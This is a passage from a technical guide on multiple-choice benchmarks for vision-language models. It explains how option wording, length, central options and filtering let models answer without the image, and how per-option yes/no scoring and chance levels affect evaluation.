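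An option list can give away the answer, as in one item from the Polish specialist examinations that Pokrywka and colleagues used. The item includes a head scan and asks which of five statements about the injury is false. Four statements describe bleeding between the skull and the brain's outer membrane. The fifth attributes the bleeding to veins beneath that membrane, which is a different injury. Anyone who knows the two conditions can pick the odd one out without seeing the scan or reading the question.

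### When the picture and the options are enough

A benchmark can pass the blind test and still have options that are too easy. Suppose a picture shows someone cutting ginger, the question is "What is the person cutting?" and the options are ginger, bread, rope and a tomato. A model has little basis for choosing an answer without the picture, but once it has the picture it can choose ginger without reading the question, because ginger is the only option shown.

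To use this shortcut, the model has to recognise ginger in the image, but it doesn't have to work out which part of the image the question is about. If the options were ginger, a knife, a chopping board and a hand, and all four were in the image, the model would need the question to choose between them.

Zhang, Li and Fernando (2025), in *Mitigating Easy Option Bias in Multiple-Choice Question Answering*, tested whether five small open VLMs could answer without the question on six image and video benchmarks. Mean accuracy was 61.11% with the image, question and options, and 51.57% without the question. They also used CLIP, a model that measures how well text matches an image, to pick the option that best matched the image without using the question. This gave 42.1% accuracy. The correct options therefore tend to fit the image better than the distractors.

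This is not always a fault in the item. A question that asks for the best description of a picture adds no information to the options, and models would answer the ginger item almost as accurately without its question. The result is more worrying for NExT-QA, which asks about causes and the order of events. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 79.6% on it with the question and 62.3% without, keeping 71% of its above-chance accuracy.

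Zhang and colleagues also report that this bias affects more than 80% of questions across the benchmarks. However, they count a question as affected if any one of the five models picks the right option without seeing the question, and five models guessing at random among five options would reach 67% by that definition. Their stricter count, which requires all five models to be right without the question, is more informative. It came to 27% of NExT-QA items, whereas five independent guessers would all be right on about 0.03%.

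Their remedy, GroundAttack, keeps the image, question and correct option and replaces the distractors:

1. A VLM writes a description of the image or video.
2. A language model reads the description, the question and the correct option, and writes 128 wrong answers.
3. A program sorts these into four groups by meaning, so that the final distractors differ from one another.
4. A model like CLIP picks the answer from each group that best matches the image.

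With the new distractors, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy on NExT-QA without the question fell from 62.3% to 25.6%, not far above the chance level of 20%. Its accuracy with the question also fell, from 79.6% to 50.4%.

It is hard to know how much of that 29-point fall comes from removing the shortcut, because the method looks for wrong answers that fit the picture as well as possible, and some of these may be correct. Zhang and colleagues inspected some of the output themselves but did not run a human study to check it. Before using such a set, an evaluator should have people answer a sample of the items to check that the answer key is still correct.

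### Filtered benchmarks and scores below chance

The obvious response to a high blind score is to delete the items that models can answer without the image. In 2024, MMStar took items from six existing benchmarks, removed those that models could answer from the text alone, and kept 1,500. MMMU-Pro similarly filtered MMMU, a collection of college-level questions, to remove items that text-only models could solve.

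Models can still answer many items in both filtered benchmarks when the question or the image is missing. Zhang and colleagues found that ViLA-3B, a small open VLM, scored 39.6% on MMStar without the questions and 40.5% with them. A blind filter is not designed to catch this, because it tests models without the image, not without the question. On a four-option version of MMMU-Pro, Asadi and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 answered 829 of 1,730 items (48%) correctly without the images. A filter removes items that particular models could guess when it was applied. Later models know more, and they may have trained on the published items.

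Asadi and colleagues therefore propose repeating the filter for each comparison. Their method, B-Clean, runs every model under comparison without images and removes each item that at least one of them answers correctly. With three models, it removed 75% of MMMU-Pro and 77% of MicroVQA. Luck could account for much of this, since three random guessers would remove 58% of four-option items and 49% of five-option items. The figures therefore do not mean that three quarters of the items can be answered without the image.

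On the remaining MicroVQA items, GPT-5.1's score fell from 61.5% to 15.4% with the images restored, which is below the 20% expected by chance with five options. The filter can cause a below-chance score by itself.

A model may know nothing about 1,000 five-option items and choose its answers from quirks in the wording, giving the same answer each time it sees an item. About 200 of its answers will be right by chance. Once the filter deletes those 200 items, the model scores 0% on the other 800, while a model that guessed at random each time would still score about 20%.

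Real models fall somewhere between these two. When the picture does not help them, they often choose the option that seems most likely from the text alone, and the filter has kept only items on which that option was wrong. In the ginger item, a blind model may well choose option C, the right-handed one. The filter would then keep the item, and a model that sees the picture but cannot make out the hand will probably choose C too.

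Chance is therefore the wrong baseline for a filtered set. B-Clean also favours any model that was not used in the filtering, because nobody has removed that model's successful guesses. For this reason, Asadi and colleagues warn against comparing such a model with those that were used.

Wang and colleagues' filtered set, also called MedQA-MM, shows the same pattern. They filtered 4,432 items for difficulty and dependence on the image, repaired answer options, and kept 1,000. Chance accuracy in the three source collections was between 20% and 26%.

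| The model receives | Accuracy on the filtered set |
|---|---|
| Image, question and options | 26.59% |
| Image and options | 28.47% |
| Question and options | 5.21% |
| Options only | 12.33% |

The 5.21% means that the text now steers models towards distractors, since uninformative text would give a score near chance. The 21-point gap between the first and third rows overstates how much the image contributes in ordinary medical questions, because the selection helped create it.

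Filtering for difficulty can also keep faulty items, because they are difficult too. Medical experts examined 70 wrong answers from the development of MedQA-MM and attributed 29 mainly to the item or its data, more than to any other cause. A model that gets such an item wrong may still have read the scan correctly.

### What an answer without the image proves

If a model answers an item correctly without the image, it either guessed luckily or did not need the image for that item. The score does not show whether the model used general knowledge, remembered the item from its training data or noticed a cue in the options. Knowledge and cues can also work together. In the Polish question about the head injury, the cue is that one statement does not belong, and only someone with medical knowledge would notice it.

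Researchers have some ways to separate memorization from other reasons a model can answer without the image or the question. Pokrywka and colleagues tested whether models could pick out the original wording of an exam question from paraphrases. They judged that the models had seen few of the questions before, yet the models still scored above chance from the options alone. The test is not conclusive, because its minimum estimates of the share of image questions seen before ranged from almost zero to 15%, depending on the model.

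Piercy and colleagues had annotators correct LVBench's answer key, and on 94 of 1,530 items the right answer moved to a different one of the original options. A model that had memorised the published key should lose marks on those items, but Gemini's blind score rose slightly overall, from 40.7% to 41.8%. This is only weak evidence against memorisation, because so few answers moved.

Training a model without images can show that a benchmark's text contains cues to the answers. Asadi and colleagues trained a text-only model with 3 billion parameters on 100,000 questions from ReXVQA, a chest X-ray benchmark, with the images removed. On a held-out test set, it beat every leading multimodal model in the comparison and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. The original model came out nine months before the benchmark, so it is unlikely to have memorised the test items and must have learned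 patterns that the training and test questions share. A high score on ReXVQA is therefore weak evidence of skill with X-rays, but the result does not show that other models rely on the same patterns.

A high blind score does not show that a model ignores the image when it has one. A person might guess that a banana in a photograph is yellow, and then look and see that it is. *Mirage Probes* (2026) argues that a model's output alone cannot show whether it used the image, and that comparing its answers with and without the image gives only indirect evidence.

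On EgoSchema, Gemini answered 80.6% of items correctly with the video and 47.6% without it, so on at least 33% of the items it was right only when it had the video. The scores don't show how much it used the video on the items it got right both times. To find out, an evaluator has to change the video so that a different option becomes correct, and see whether the model's answer changes too.

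## Cues in the wording of the options: the central option and the longest option

Anyone can solve the ginger item without the image by choosing the most common version of each detail in its four options. Three slices, ginger and the left hand each appear in three options, while two slices, carrot and the right hand each appear in one. Option A combines the three common details. This method requires no knowledge of cooking and works in every rotation of the list.

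### How small edits create a central option

The majority leads to the correct option because each distractor is a copy of it with one detail changed. Every distractor therefore differs from the correct option in one detail and from the other distractors in two. The correct option's differences add up to three, and each distractor's add up to five. With $M$ distractors that each change a different detail, the totals are

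$$\text{correct option: } M \qquad\qquad \text{each distractor: } 1 + 2(M-1) = 2M-1$$

With two or more distractors, the correct option has the smallest total, so it is the central option, the one most like the rest. With a single distractor, both totals are 1, so neither option is central.

Benchmark makers have good reason to write distractors like this, because a model can easily reject unrelated ones but needs visual detail to tell two slices from three. For TemporalBench, Cai and colleagues collected descriptions of 2,179 short videos, averaging 42 words each. Three language models then proposed up to nine changes of wording and six changes in the order of events for each description, and the researchers reviewed the results, producing almost 10,000 false captions. Although such edits make an item harder for a model that relies on the video, they can help one that only compares the options.

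To test whether a model uses this cue, Cai and colleagues moved the centre. They gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, the options without the video. In the ordinary sets, all three distractors were edits of the true caption. In the altered sets, one distractor was an edit of the true caption, and the other two were edits of that distractor. An altered set for the ginger item would be:

- three slices of ginger, left hand (true)
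- two slices of ginger, left hand (false, and now central)
- two slices of ginger, right hand
- two slices of carrot, left hand

The majority now gives two slices of ginger and the left hand, which is false.

| Options, shown without the video | Chose the true caption | Chose the first false caption |
|---|---|---|
| All distractors are edits of the true caption | 83.3% | 6.4% |
| Two distractors are edits of the first false caption | 17.7% | 66.4% |

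Most of GPT-4o's choices moved with the centre. (One sentence in the paper gives 6.4% for the true caption in the altered sets, but that figure belongs to the false caption in the ordinary sets.)

The true captions must contain some cue besides the central position, perhaps that a description of a real event reads more naturally than an edited one. In the altered sets, the true caption and the two outer distractors are all one edit away from the central caption, so similarity cannot separate them. GPT-4o still chose the true caption in 17.7% of cases, against an average of about 8% for each outer distractor. It also picked the true caption 67.7% of the time when it saw only that caption and one distractor, where chance is 50% and there is no centre.

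Because GPT-4o had no video, the experiment does not show how much a model relies on which caption is central when it has the video. Running the altered sets with the video would not settle this by itself. The central false caption is also the distractor closest to the truth, so a model that fails to detect one detail will tend to choose it anyway. A better test would show the video with only the true caption and the central false one, then add the two outer distractors. If adding them makes the model choose the false caption more often relative to the true one, the model is using the false caption's central position among the options.

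### The same cue in human tests

Test designers call this cue convergence. In *Convergence principles*, White and Zammarelli (1981) proposed three rules for finding the correct answer to some intelligence-test questions from the options alone. They applied the rules to two tests and reported an experiment that supported the idea. NCCPA (2021), which certifies physician assistants in the United States, warns question writers in a handout that test-takers can guess by picking the option whose terms recur most often in the list.

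For the human parallel, Cai and colleagues cite a different work, Furman and Wang's 2008 paper *Similarity Effect and Optimal Control of Multiple-Choice Decision Making*. Rather than studying people taking tests, it simulates a brain circuit that judges the direction of moving dots and compares the simulation with data from monkeys.

Picking the option that has the most in common with the others does not always give the right answer. In *Multiple-Choice Answers*, Smith (1998) printed the options of five questions from Ohio's high school graduation test and invited readers to guess the answers without the questions. The options for one question about rainfall were 2 5/8, 3 3/8, 3 7/8 and 2 7/8 inches. The fraction 7/8 appears twice, but the answer is 2 5/8. The cue depends on how the writer made the distractors, so an evaluator has to measure it separately for each benchmark.

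### When the correct option is longer or shorter

The NCCPA handout also warns about correct options that are longer and more detailed than the others. Writers can easily make this mistake by adding details to make the correct option strictly true while taking less care over the false ones. A longer correct option raises a model's score only if the model prefers long options, and that preference lowers the score when a distractor is the longest.

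Atabuzzaman, Alomari and Thomas (2026), in *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering*, measured this preference. They started from the hard items that Atabuzzaman, Asgarov and Thomas had used to study position and label bias. Each item has a photograph and four descriptions. They used GPT-4o to rewrite each item in four versions: all options long, all short, only the correct option short, and only the correct option long. The short descriptions were about half as long and kept two or three visible features. The correct option stayed in the same position across versions, so position could not explain any difference between them. The full set has 5,976 items on birds, dogs, aircraft, cars and food.

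These are the results for birds when the descriptions do not name the species:

| Model | All long | All short | Only correct short | Only correct long | Gap between last two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B | 26.7% | 31.2% | 8.9% | 96.8% | 87.9 points |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 64.9% | 61.0% | 26.6% | 93.4% | 66.8 points |
| GPT-4o | 71.2% | 62.8% | 45.2% | 92.8% | 47.7 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 65.3% | 54.5% | 54.5% | 80.0% | 25.5 points |

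Qwen2.5-VL-7B scores close to chance or above 90% on the same birds, depending on which option is long. Bias doesn't explain the whole gap. A long correct description gives the model more features to check against the photograph, so even a model with no preference for length might do better with it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 54.5% when only the correct option was short, the same as when all options were short, so lengthening the distractors did not lower its overall score. LLaVA-v1.5-7B, by contrast, scored 8.9%, which is far below chance and too low to be explained by a lack of information alone.

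A smaller experiment separates length from information more cleanly. The researchers started with bare species names as the options, then added descriptions to the distractors only. The extra details should have made the distractors easier to reject, but Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy fell from 67.0% to 53.3%. InternVL2.5-8B's rose slightly, from 47.1% to 48.6%. When only the correct name had a description, Qwen scored 93.2% and InternVL 89.6%. Atabuzzaman and colleagues attribute the whole 39.9-point gap between Qwen's two scores with descriptions to length. But a correct description is also useful evidence, so only the 13.7-point fall is clearly a bias.

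Length matters most when the model is unsure of the answer, just as label preferences grew stronger on hard items. Including the species' names in the descriptions narrowed the gap on birds to 43.2 points for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 15.5 for GPT-4o and 12.5 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. On food, which Qwen recognised much more easily, its gap was 13.5 points even without names. Larger models did not reliably have smaller gaps. On birds without names, the gap was 43.3 points for the 3B version of Qwen2.5-VL, 66.8 for the 7B and 56.1 for the 32B. All the models in the study date from 2025 or earlier, and the gap tends to be smaller in the more recent ones, so current models may well have smaller gaps.

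Blurring the photographs widened the gap, whereas adding names narrowed it. On birds without names, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score with all options long fell from 64.9% to 35.7% after blurring, and the gap grew from 66.8 to 72.0 points. With names, the gap grew much more, from 43.2 to 69.7 points. With blurred photographs and no names, the model still scored 83.7% when only the correct option was long. A model that can barely make out the pictures could therefore score highly on a benchmark whose correct options are usually the longest.

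### Reading the preference layer by layer

Atabuzzaman and colleagues also examined where in the model the preference appears. A language model passes its input through a stack of layers, 28 in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. A final output step turns the last layer's vector into a probability for each token. A method called the logit lens applies that output step to the vectors of earlier layers. Restricting the output to the letters A to D gives a probability for each option at every layer, as if the model had to answer at that point.

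The researchers applied this to 200 bird items in which only the correct option was short. At each layer $\ell$ they computed

$$\Delta_\ell = P_\ell(\text{longest distractor}) - P_\ell(\text{correct option})$$

The average difference was close to zero or slightly negative in the early layers and became consistently positive at about layer 14. The model's leading answer typically stopped changing by layer 24, and it was wrong on 144 of the 200 items. On those items, the average long distractor reached a probability of 0.31 in the late layers, while the correct option fell to 0.10. The long distractors typically overtook the correct option at layer 19 with clear photographs and at layer 11 with blurred ones.

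The measurements support the claim that the preference for long options is visible well before the output step and that a clear picture delays it. They don't establish the study's stronger conclusion, that the early layers contain enough visual evidence for the correct answer and the late layers suppress it. In the early layers all the options have probabilities near 0.25, as they would if the model had not yet formed an answer. The lens can also miss information, because training fits the output step to the last layer's vectors, and an earlier layer may hold the same information in a different form. The rise of the distractors on the 144 items is unsurprising, since the researchers selected those items because a distractor won.

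One of the study's own remedies tests the claim better. This remedy was a fixed rule that replaced the model's final answer with the answer from layers 5 to 12 when the two disagreed and the final answer was the longer option. If those layers held the correct answer, the rule should rarely have replaced a correct long option. Accuracy rose from 26.6% to 45.5% when only the correct option was short, but fell from 93.4% to 24.7% when only the correct option was long.

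Random early answers would have done almost the same. With a short correct option, they would rescue a quarter of the 73.4% of items that the model got wrong:

$$26.6 + 0.25 \times 73.4 \approx 45.0$$

When the correct option is long, random early answers would agree with the model's correct answers only a quarter of the time, leaving about 23.4%. So this method could apparently read little from layers 5 to 12 about which option was right. A second version of the rule, which used knowledge of whether the correct option was short or long, reached 48.4% and 95.0%. Random early answers would also explain most of that gain, and an evaluator in a real test would not know whether the correct option was short or long. The study presents this version only as an upper limit.

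### Correcting the scores for length

A simpler remedy is to adjust the option scores and leave the model's layers alone. Atabuzzaman and colleagues tried two such corrections. One subtracts how probable an option is without the image, a measure called pointwise mutual information (PMI):

$$\text{PMI}(o) = \log P(o \mid I, Q) - \log P(o)$$

Here $o$ is the option, $I$ the image and $Q$ the question. The other correction, length normalisation, divides the option's log-probability by its length in tokens raised to a power $\alpha$, which sets the strength of the correction. Anyone who copies this formula should check whether it favours long or short options. Log-probabilities are negative, so dividing by a larger number raises a long option's score. The published results moved towards short options, so the study's program probably applied the division differently.

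For Qwen2.5-VL-7B on birds without species names, the results were:

| Correction | Only correct short | Only correct long | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6% | 93.4% | 60.0% |
| PMI | 46.5% | 74.5% | 60.5% |
| Length normalisation, $\alpha = 1$ | 41.9% | 85.8% | 63.9% |
| Length normalisation, $\alpha = 0.1$ | 30.5% | 92.2% | 61.4% |

Both corrections help when the correct option is short and hurt when it is long. A length penalty lowers the score of every long option, whether or not it is correct, and the strength of the model's preference for long options varies from item to item. Suppose the picture adds 0.5 to the correct option's score, and on one item the preference adds 1.0 to each long distractor. A penalty of 0.8 lowers those distractors to 0.2, so the model chooses the short correct option. On another item, the correct option is long and the preference adds only 0.2. Without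 the penalty, the model chooses this option because it scores 0.7 and the short distractors score zero. The same penalty lowers its score to -0.1, so the model chooses a distractor instead.

The average in the last column is not the best measure of success. The 93.4% was inflated, since the model scored 64.9% when all options were long, so a good correction should lower it. PMI does reduce the bias, narrowing the gap from 66.8 to 28.0 points. But we cannot tell from the two scores alone whether the correct answers it lost were lucky guesses or were based on the photograph.

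Changing the prompt also has drawbacks. Giving Qwen GPT-4o's description of each photograph along with the item reduced the gap to 22.3 points, but the resulting score partly reflects GPT-4o's ability. With Qwen's own descriptions, the gap was 29.2 points, and accuracy with all options long dropped from 64.9% to 59.3%. Asking about each option separately also narrows the gap, but it somewhat lowers accuracy when the options are equally long. Telling Qwen to reject three options and taking the remaining one as its answer reduced the gap only to 50.4 points and lowered accuracy with all options long to 52.8%.

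### Finding wording flaws before release

It is better to fix the items before publishing scores on them. The first check is to apply two fixed rules like those that Piercy and colleagues tried, one that always picks the longest option and one that always picks the option most similar to the others. On a four-option benchmark, both rules should score near 25%. This check catches the obvious cases, but a similarity measure based on shared words can miss details that the options express in different ways.

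*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that uses language models to judge multiple-choice items against 19 rules from education research. These include keeping options equal in length and avoiding convergence cues. The tool sends a separate prompt for each rule, containing the rule's definition and six examples. The best single judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, agreed with human annotators on 82% of judgements about benchmark items, but always answering "no flaw" would have agreed on 74%. The tool's flags are useful for choosing which items a person should read, but not for deleting items automatically.

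Balepur and colleagues audited 12 text-only benchmarks and found convergence cues throughout only one, TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. Unequal option lengths were more common in HellaSwag, a sentence-completion benchmark, where the tool flagged 52% of items.

BenchMarker also has a shortcut check, but it is less suitable for visual items. Three models see only the options, choose an answer and guess what the question was. The tool flags the item if they choose correctly but guess a different question. This makes sense for a text-only benchmark, because a model that can reconstruct the question may then answer it properly. In the ginger item, however, a model could pick A by majority and correctly guess that the question was "What does the image show?" The item would pass the check even though the model had not seen the image. The rules about length and convergence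 do not have this problem.

### Rewriting the distractors

Fixing a benchmark can introduce new flaws. GoldenSwag, a cleaned version of HellaSwag, reduced the share of items with options of unequal length from 52% to 43%, but the share with grammatical mismatches rose from 68% to 79%. MMLU-Pro added distractors written by language models to the questions in MMLU, and the share of items flagged for having more than one correct answer rose from 10% to 22%. One item asks about the change in an atomic number. The correct answer is "zero", but a new distractor, "does not change", means the same thing.

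Asking a language model to fix the flaws does not solve this. Balepur and colleagues gave three models TruthfulQA items and the flaws BenchMarker had found in them, and asked for rewrites. The share of items with two or more flaws fell from 97% to between 64% and 68%, but more than half of the rewritten items had a new flaw. Some of these new flaws may be mistakes by the judges. Even so, whoever rewrites an item should rerun all the checks, not only the one it failed.

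To keep the correct option from standing out by its length, the NCCPA handout recommends moving details from it into the question. In the ginger item, only option A mentions the knife. The question could become "A person is using a knife. What does the image show?", and option A could then end with "left hand" like the others. The benchmark maker could also lengthen the distractors, as long as each one still contains something false.

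The central option needs a different repair, because options of equal length can still have a centre. One way is to vary two details and use every combination:

- three slices, left hand
- three slices, right hand
- two slices, left hand
- two slices, right hand

Each number and each hand now appears twice, so none is in the majority. The item no longer tests whether the model recognises ginger. A model that can count the slices but cannot identify the hand will be right half the time.

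For long captions with many details, the benchmark maker can instead choose the central option at random. In a quarter of the items, the true caption is then the centre, and all the distractors are edits of it. In the rest, the centre is a false caption, as in Cai and colleagues' altered sets. If the centre were always false, a model could learn to avoid it. With the random mixture, always picking the central option scores 25%. At the rates that Cai and colleagues measured, GPT-4o without the video would score about 34% on this mixture, compared with 83.3% on the ordinary sets. The nine points above chance would have to come from other cues, such as how natural the true caption sounds.

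## Asking about each option separately: prompts, scoring rules and chance levels

Repairing every option list in a benchmark takes a lot of work and can introduce new flaws. An evaluator can instead keep the options and ask about each one separately, in a per-option yes/no test. The test needs options written as statements that make sense alone, and a rule for combining the four answers into one score.

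### Turning one item into four statements

The evaluator writes one sentence frame that combines the question with an option, then fills it with each option in turn. The ginger item becomes:

```
The image shows exactly three slices of ginger and a knife in the left hand.
The image shows exactly two slices of ginger and a knife in the left hand.
The image shows exactly three slices of ginger and a knife in the right hand.
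The image shows exactly three slices of carrot and a knife in the left hand.
```

The model receives each statement with the image and the line "Is this statement correct? Please answer Yes or No." The right answers are yes, no, no and no. Every prompt has to start a new conversation, because otherwise the earlier statements remain in the model's input and it has most of the list again.

The shared frame also changes the item. In the original list, option A was the longest and the only one to mention the knife, but all four statements now mention it. This is an improvement, but a lower score could come from the new wording rather than the new format. To compare the formats fairly, the evaluator should rerun the full-list prompt with the reworded options.

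The statements have to repeat any information in the question. The bird questions that Tan and colleagues converted ask about a particular level of classification, so each statement says that the bird belongs to a certain order or family. Likewise, the option "left" for the question "Which hand is holding the knife?" becomes "The left hand is holding the knife".

When a model is asked a yes/no question about each option, every distractor has to be false by itself, not just worse than the correct option. *Tinted Frames* (2026) used GPT-5.1 to rewrite questions from two image benchmarks in multiple-choice, open-ended and yes/no form. Annotators then checked that the correct option in each multiple-choice version was unambiguously the best choice. That check would be too weak for asking about each option separately. If one distractor in the ginger item were "somebody preparing food", option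 A would still be the best description, but a model would be right to say yes to both. Questions about the best caption or the most likely cause often have this problem, and the evaluator has to reword them or leave them out. "None of the above" can't be asked about separately either, because it refers to the other options.

Other items are easy to convert because their options are already statements. In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) sorted benchmark questions by how a program could grade them without asking the model to choose a letter. In the physics and chemistry parts of EMMA, a test of reasoning with images, 50.3% of the questions depended so heavily on their options that the researchers turned each option into a statement. However, they put all the statements in one prompt and asked for a list of True and False answers. The model can still compare the options,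 so most of the cues in the list remain.

*An adapted process to develop customized assessments* describes a biology test whose developers followed useful rules for writing statements: they avoided absolute words, double negatives and multiple clauses. The ginger statements don't quite follow these rules, because each combines a number, a food and a hand. Separate statements about each detail would show which detail the model gets wrong. But "the knife is in the left hand" is true of three of the four original options, so the answers would no longer give a score for the same item.

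### Which cues disappear

Separate prompts remove the cues that depend on seeing several options at once:

| Cue | Full list | Two options | One option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position or label | Yes | Yes | No |
| Central option | Yes | No | No |
| Length compared with other options | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ruling out the other options | Yes | Yes | No |
| Option implausible in itself | Yes | Yes | Yes |
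| Option matches the image, whatever the question | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Elimination can matter a lot in questions about species. Suppose a model can recognize only three of the four birds listed. If the photograph shows none of those three, it can pick the fourth by ruling them out. In the yes/no test, it has to judge whether the photograph shows that species, with no other names to rule out.

With separate prompts, the model can no longer compare the options' lengths, but it may still accept a long, detailed statement more readily than a short one. This may be why separate prompts narrowed but did not close the gap in the length experiments by Atabuzzaman and colleagues.

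An implausible option is still easy to reject. A model needs no picture to doubt that somebody is slicing ginger with a spoon.

A model can also answer correctly by matching an option to the image without understanding the question, as in the earlier item where ginger was the only option in the picture. The evaluator should therefore still run the statements without the image and check whether the distractors name things in the picture.

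### Showing two options at a time

To address the problem of the central option, Cai and colleagues paired the correct option with one distractor at a time. The ginger item therefore needs three prompts: three slices against two, the left hand against the right, and ginger against carrot. Each option also includes the rest of the description. Multiple binary accuracy counts the item as right only if the model chooses the correct option in all three prompts.

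"Binary" here means that the model chooses between two options, not that it answers yes or no. *PerceptionLM* (Cho, Madotto and colleagues, 2025) adopted the same measure for the detailed questions about actions in its video benchmark, PLM-VideoBench. The prompt lists options (A) and (B) and asks for the best one. Each item has three such prompts, and the model has to get all three right.

A pair of options has no central one, but the other cues in the option list remain. A model that always picks the longer option would get all three pairs right in the original wording of the ginger item, and a model that can rule out two slices can choose three slices by elimination. GPT-4o's results on TemporalBench suggest that such cues matter. Its multiple binary accuracy was 26.5% without the video and 38.5% with it, compared with 9.5% for coin flips.

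A model's preference for A or B can also affect the result. The evaluator can ask about each pair in both orders and require the correct choice each time, which takes six prompts for a four-option item.

### Scoring rules and chance levels

These are the main scoring rules for an item with one correct option and three distractors:

| Scoring rule | Prompts per item | What the model has to do | Score from random answers | Score from always answering "no" |
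|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-statement accuracy | 4 | Judge a statement correctly; each counts separately | 50% | 75% |
| Exact-pattern score | 4 | Say yes to the correct option and no to every distractor | 1/16, or 6.25% | 0% |
| Highest-yes score | 4 | Give the correct option the highest probability of "yes" | 1/4, or 25% | Depends on the probabilities |
| Multiple binary accuracy | 3 | Choose the correct option in every pair | 1/8, or 12.5% | Does not apply |

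Single-statement accuracy is easy to misread because three quarters of the statements are false. A model that always answers "no" scores 75% without using the image, while a model with a strong yes-bias, a tendency to answer "yes" whatever the image shows, scores close to 25%. The rates at which the model accepts correct options and rejects distractors are more informative. Their average is 50% for a model that always gives the same answer.

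The exact-pattern score gives no credit for a constant answer, but its chance level depends on how often the model says yes. If a model says yes at random with probability $q$, it gets the whole pattern right with probability

$$q(1-q)^3$$

This is 6.25% when $q$ is one half and peaks at about 10.5% when $q$ is one quarter, the true share of correct statements. A model could therefore gain four points by saying yes less often, without recognising what is in the image any better.

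For the pairwise test, the chance level with $M$ distractors is $(1/2)^M$, while the full-list prompt has a chance level of $1/(M+1)$. Cai and colleagues printed the comparison between the two the wrong way round. The correct inequality is

$$\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^M < \frac{1}{M+1} \qquad \text{for } M \geq 2$$

With one distractor, the chance level is 1/2 in both the pairwise test and the multiple-choice test. With two distractors, it is 1/4 in the pairwise test and 1/3 in the multiple-choice test, and with three it is 1/8 and 1/4. Cai and colleagues were right that random guessing succeeds less often in the pairwise test, but this follows from the corrected inequality, not the printed one.

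When the number of options varies between items, the evaluator has to calculate chance for each item and average the results. Chance on TemporalBench is 9.5%, even though the benchmark averages about 4.5 false captions per video and $(1/2)^{4.5}$ is only about 4.4%. Videos with few false captions are much easier to guess, and they raise the average. Chance ranges from 5.6% to 13.7% across the seven collections the videos come from.

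These figures also assume that the model guesses independently on every pair. A model may instead rank the captions in a fixed order that has nothing to do with the video. It then gets every pair right whenever it ranks the correct caption first. If all four options are equally likely to be ranked first, this happens on 25% of items, twice the official chance level. A score of 20% on four-option items is therefore weak evidence that a model uses the video.

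Cai and colleagues report two scores for GPT-4o from the same two-option prompts, differing only in the scoring rule. The model chose correctly in 75.7% of the individual pairs, and in every pair for 38.5% of the videos. Readers could easily mistake the higher figure for an ordinary multiple-choice score and wrongly conclude that removing the list halved the model's accuracy.

### Using probabilities or written answers

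Tan and colleagues asked for "Yes" or "No", while Hu and Liu asked for "True" or "False". A model may accept a statement more readily under one wording, so the evaluator should use the same wording for every model. Testing a few hundred statements with both wordings would show whether the choice matters.

As with letters, the evaluator can use either the model's written answers or its probabilities. Written answers are enough for the exact-pattern score. The highest-yes score needs a number for each option, because written answers alone would often leave several options tied. That number is usually the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no".

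The choice can change the result. Here are the probabilities of "yes" that three imaginary models might give for the ginger item:

| Statement | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three slices of ginger, left hand | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Two slices of ginger, left hand | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Three slices of ginger, right hand | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Three slices of carrot, left hand | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
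| **Statements judged correctly** | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| **Exact pattern** | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| **Highest yes** | Right | Right | Right |

If each model writes the more probable answer, Model 2 accepts two false statements and Model 3 accepts none of the four. Both still rank the correct option first, so they get the same highest-yes score as Model 1.

The highest-yes score measures whether the model can tell which option fits best, not whether it would accept that option when asked about it alone. It also brings back some elimination credit, the accuracy a model owes to ruling out weak distractors. Model 3 gives the correct option a probability of only 0.40 but is still marked correct because the other options are lower. A general preference for long statements can also affect the ranking, even though the model never sees two options together. Reporting this score next to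 the exact-pattern score is useful because the difference between them shows how often a model ranks the options correctly but sets the threshold between yes and no in the wrong place.

If a model does not provide probabilities, the evaluator can ask about each statement several times and count the yes answers. Ten repetitions would take 40 prompts for a four-option item, and the method works only if the model's answers vary between runs.

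### When no option or several options get a yes

A full-list prompt forces the model to choose one option, but separate prompts can produce no yes answers or more than one. Tan and colleagues marked both cases as wrong, on the grounds that the model was uncertain. This is the simplest rule for a test, and it gives the exact-pattern score. The evaluator should still report how often each case occurs, because a model that rejects every option has a different problem from one that confidently accepts a single distractor.

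Hu and Liu wanted to obtain better answers from a model, not to measure it, so their method, Binary Verification, tries to settle every item:

1. If exactly one option gets a True, the method returns that option.
2. If several do, it asks the True/False questions again for those options only. If this does not leave exactly one, it shows the model a short list of the options that got a True and asks for one choice.
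3. If none does, it repeats the questions for all the options. If this does not help, it shows the model the full list.

Each True/False prompt contains only one option, so dropping the other options from the set does not change the prompt. A retry can therefore produce a different answer only through randomness in the model's output, and it achieves nothing if the evaluator has switched that randomness off. Hu and Liu ran their experiments without retries and went straight to the list.

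Falling back to a list is more effective, but it brings back the cues that the separate prompts removed, and it affects a large share of items. In one experiment, GPT-4o had to find the object that a phrase described, choosing among boxes drawn on the image. It said True to exactly one box on 41.0% of the items, to several on 45.5% and to none on 11.0%. The remaining 2.5% had no valid box. More than half of the final answers therefore came from a prompt that let the model choose between boxes.

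With four options, random answers score 25% under this method, because it treats all the options alike and always ends with one choice. A model that says True to everything, or False to everything, gets the same score as it does when shown the full list. The method is therefore safe to use in an application, but it can hide a severe yes-bias in a test.

Hu and Liu also suggest telling the model to answer False when it is uncertain. This reduces the number of options the model marks True, which may help when it marks too many. In a test, the instruction changes the exact-pattern score even if the model reads the image equally well, so the evaluator should give it to every model and report it.

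### The cost in model calls

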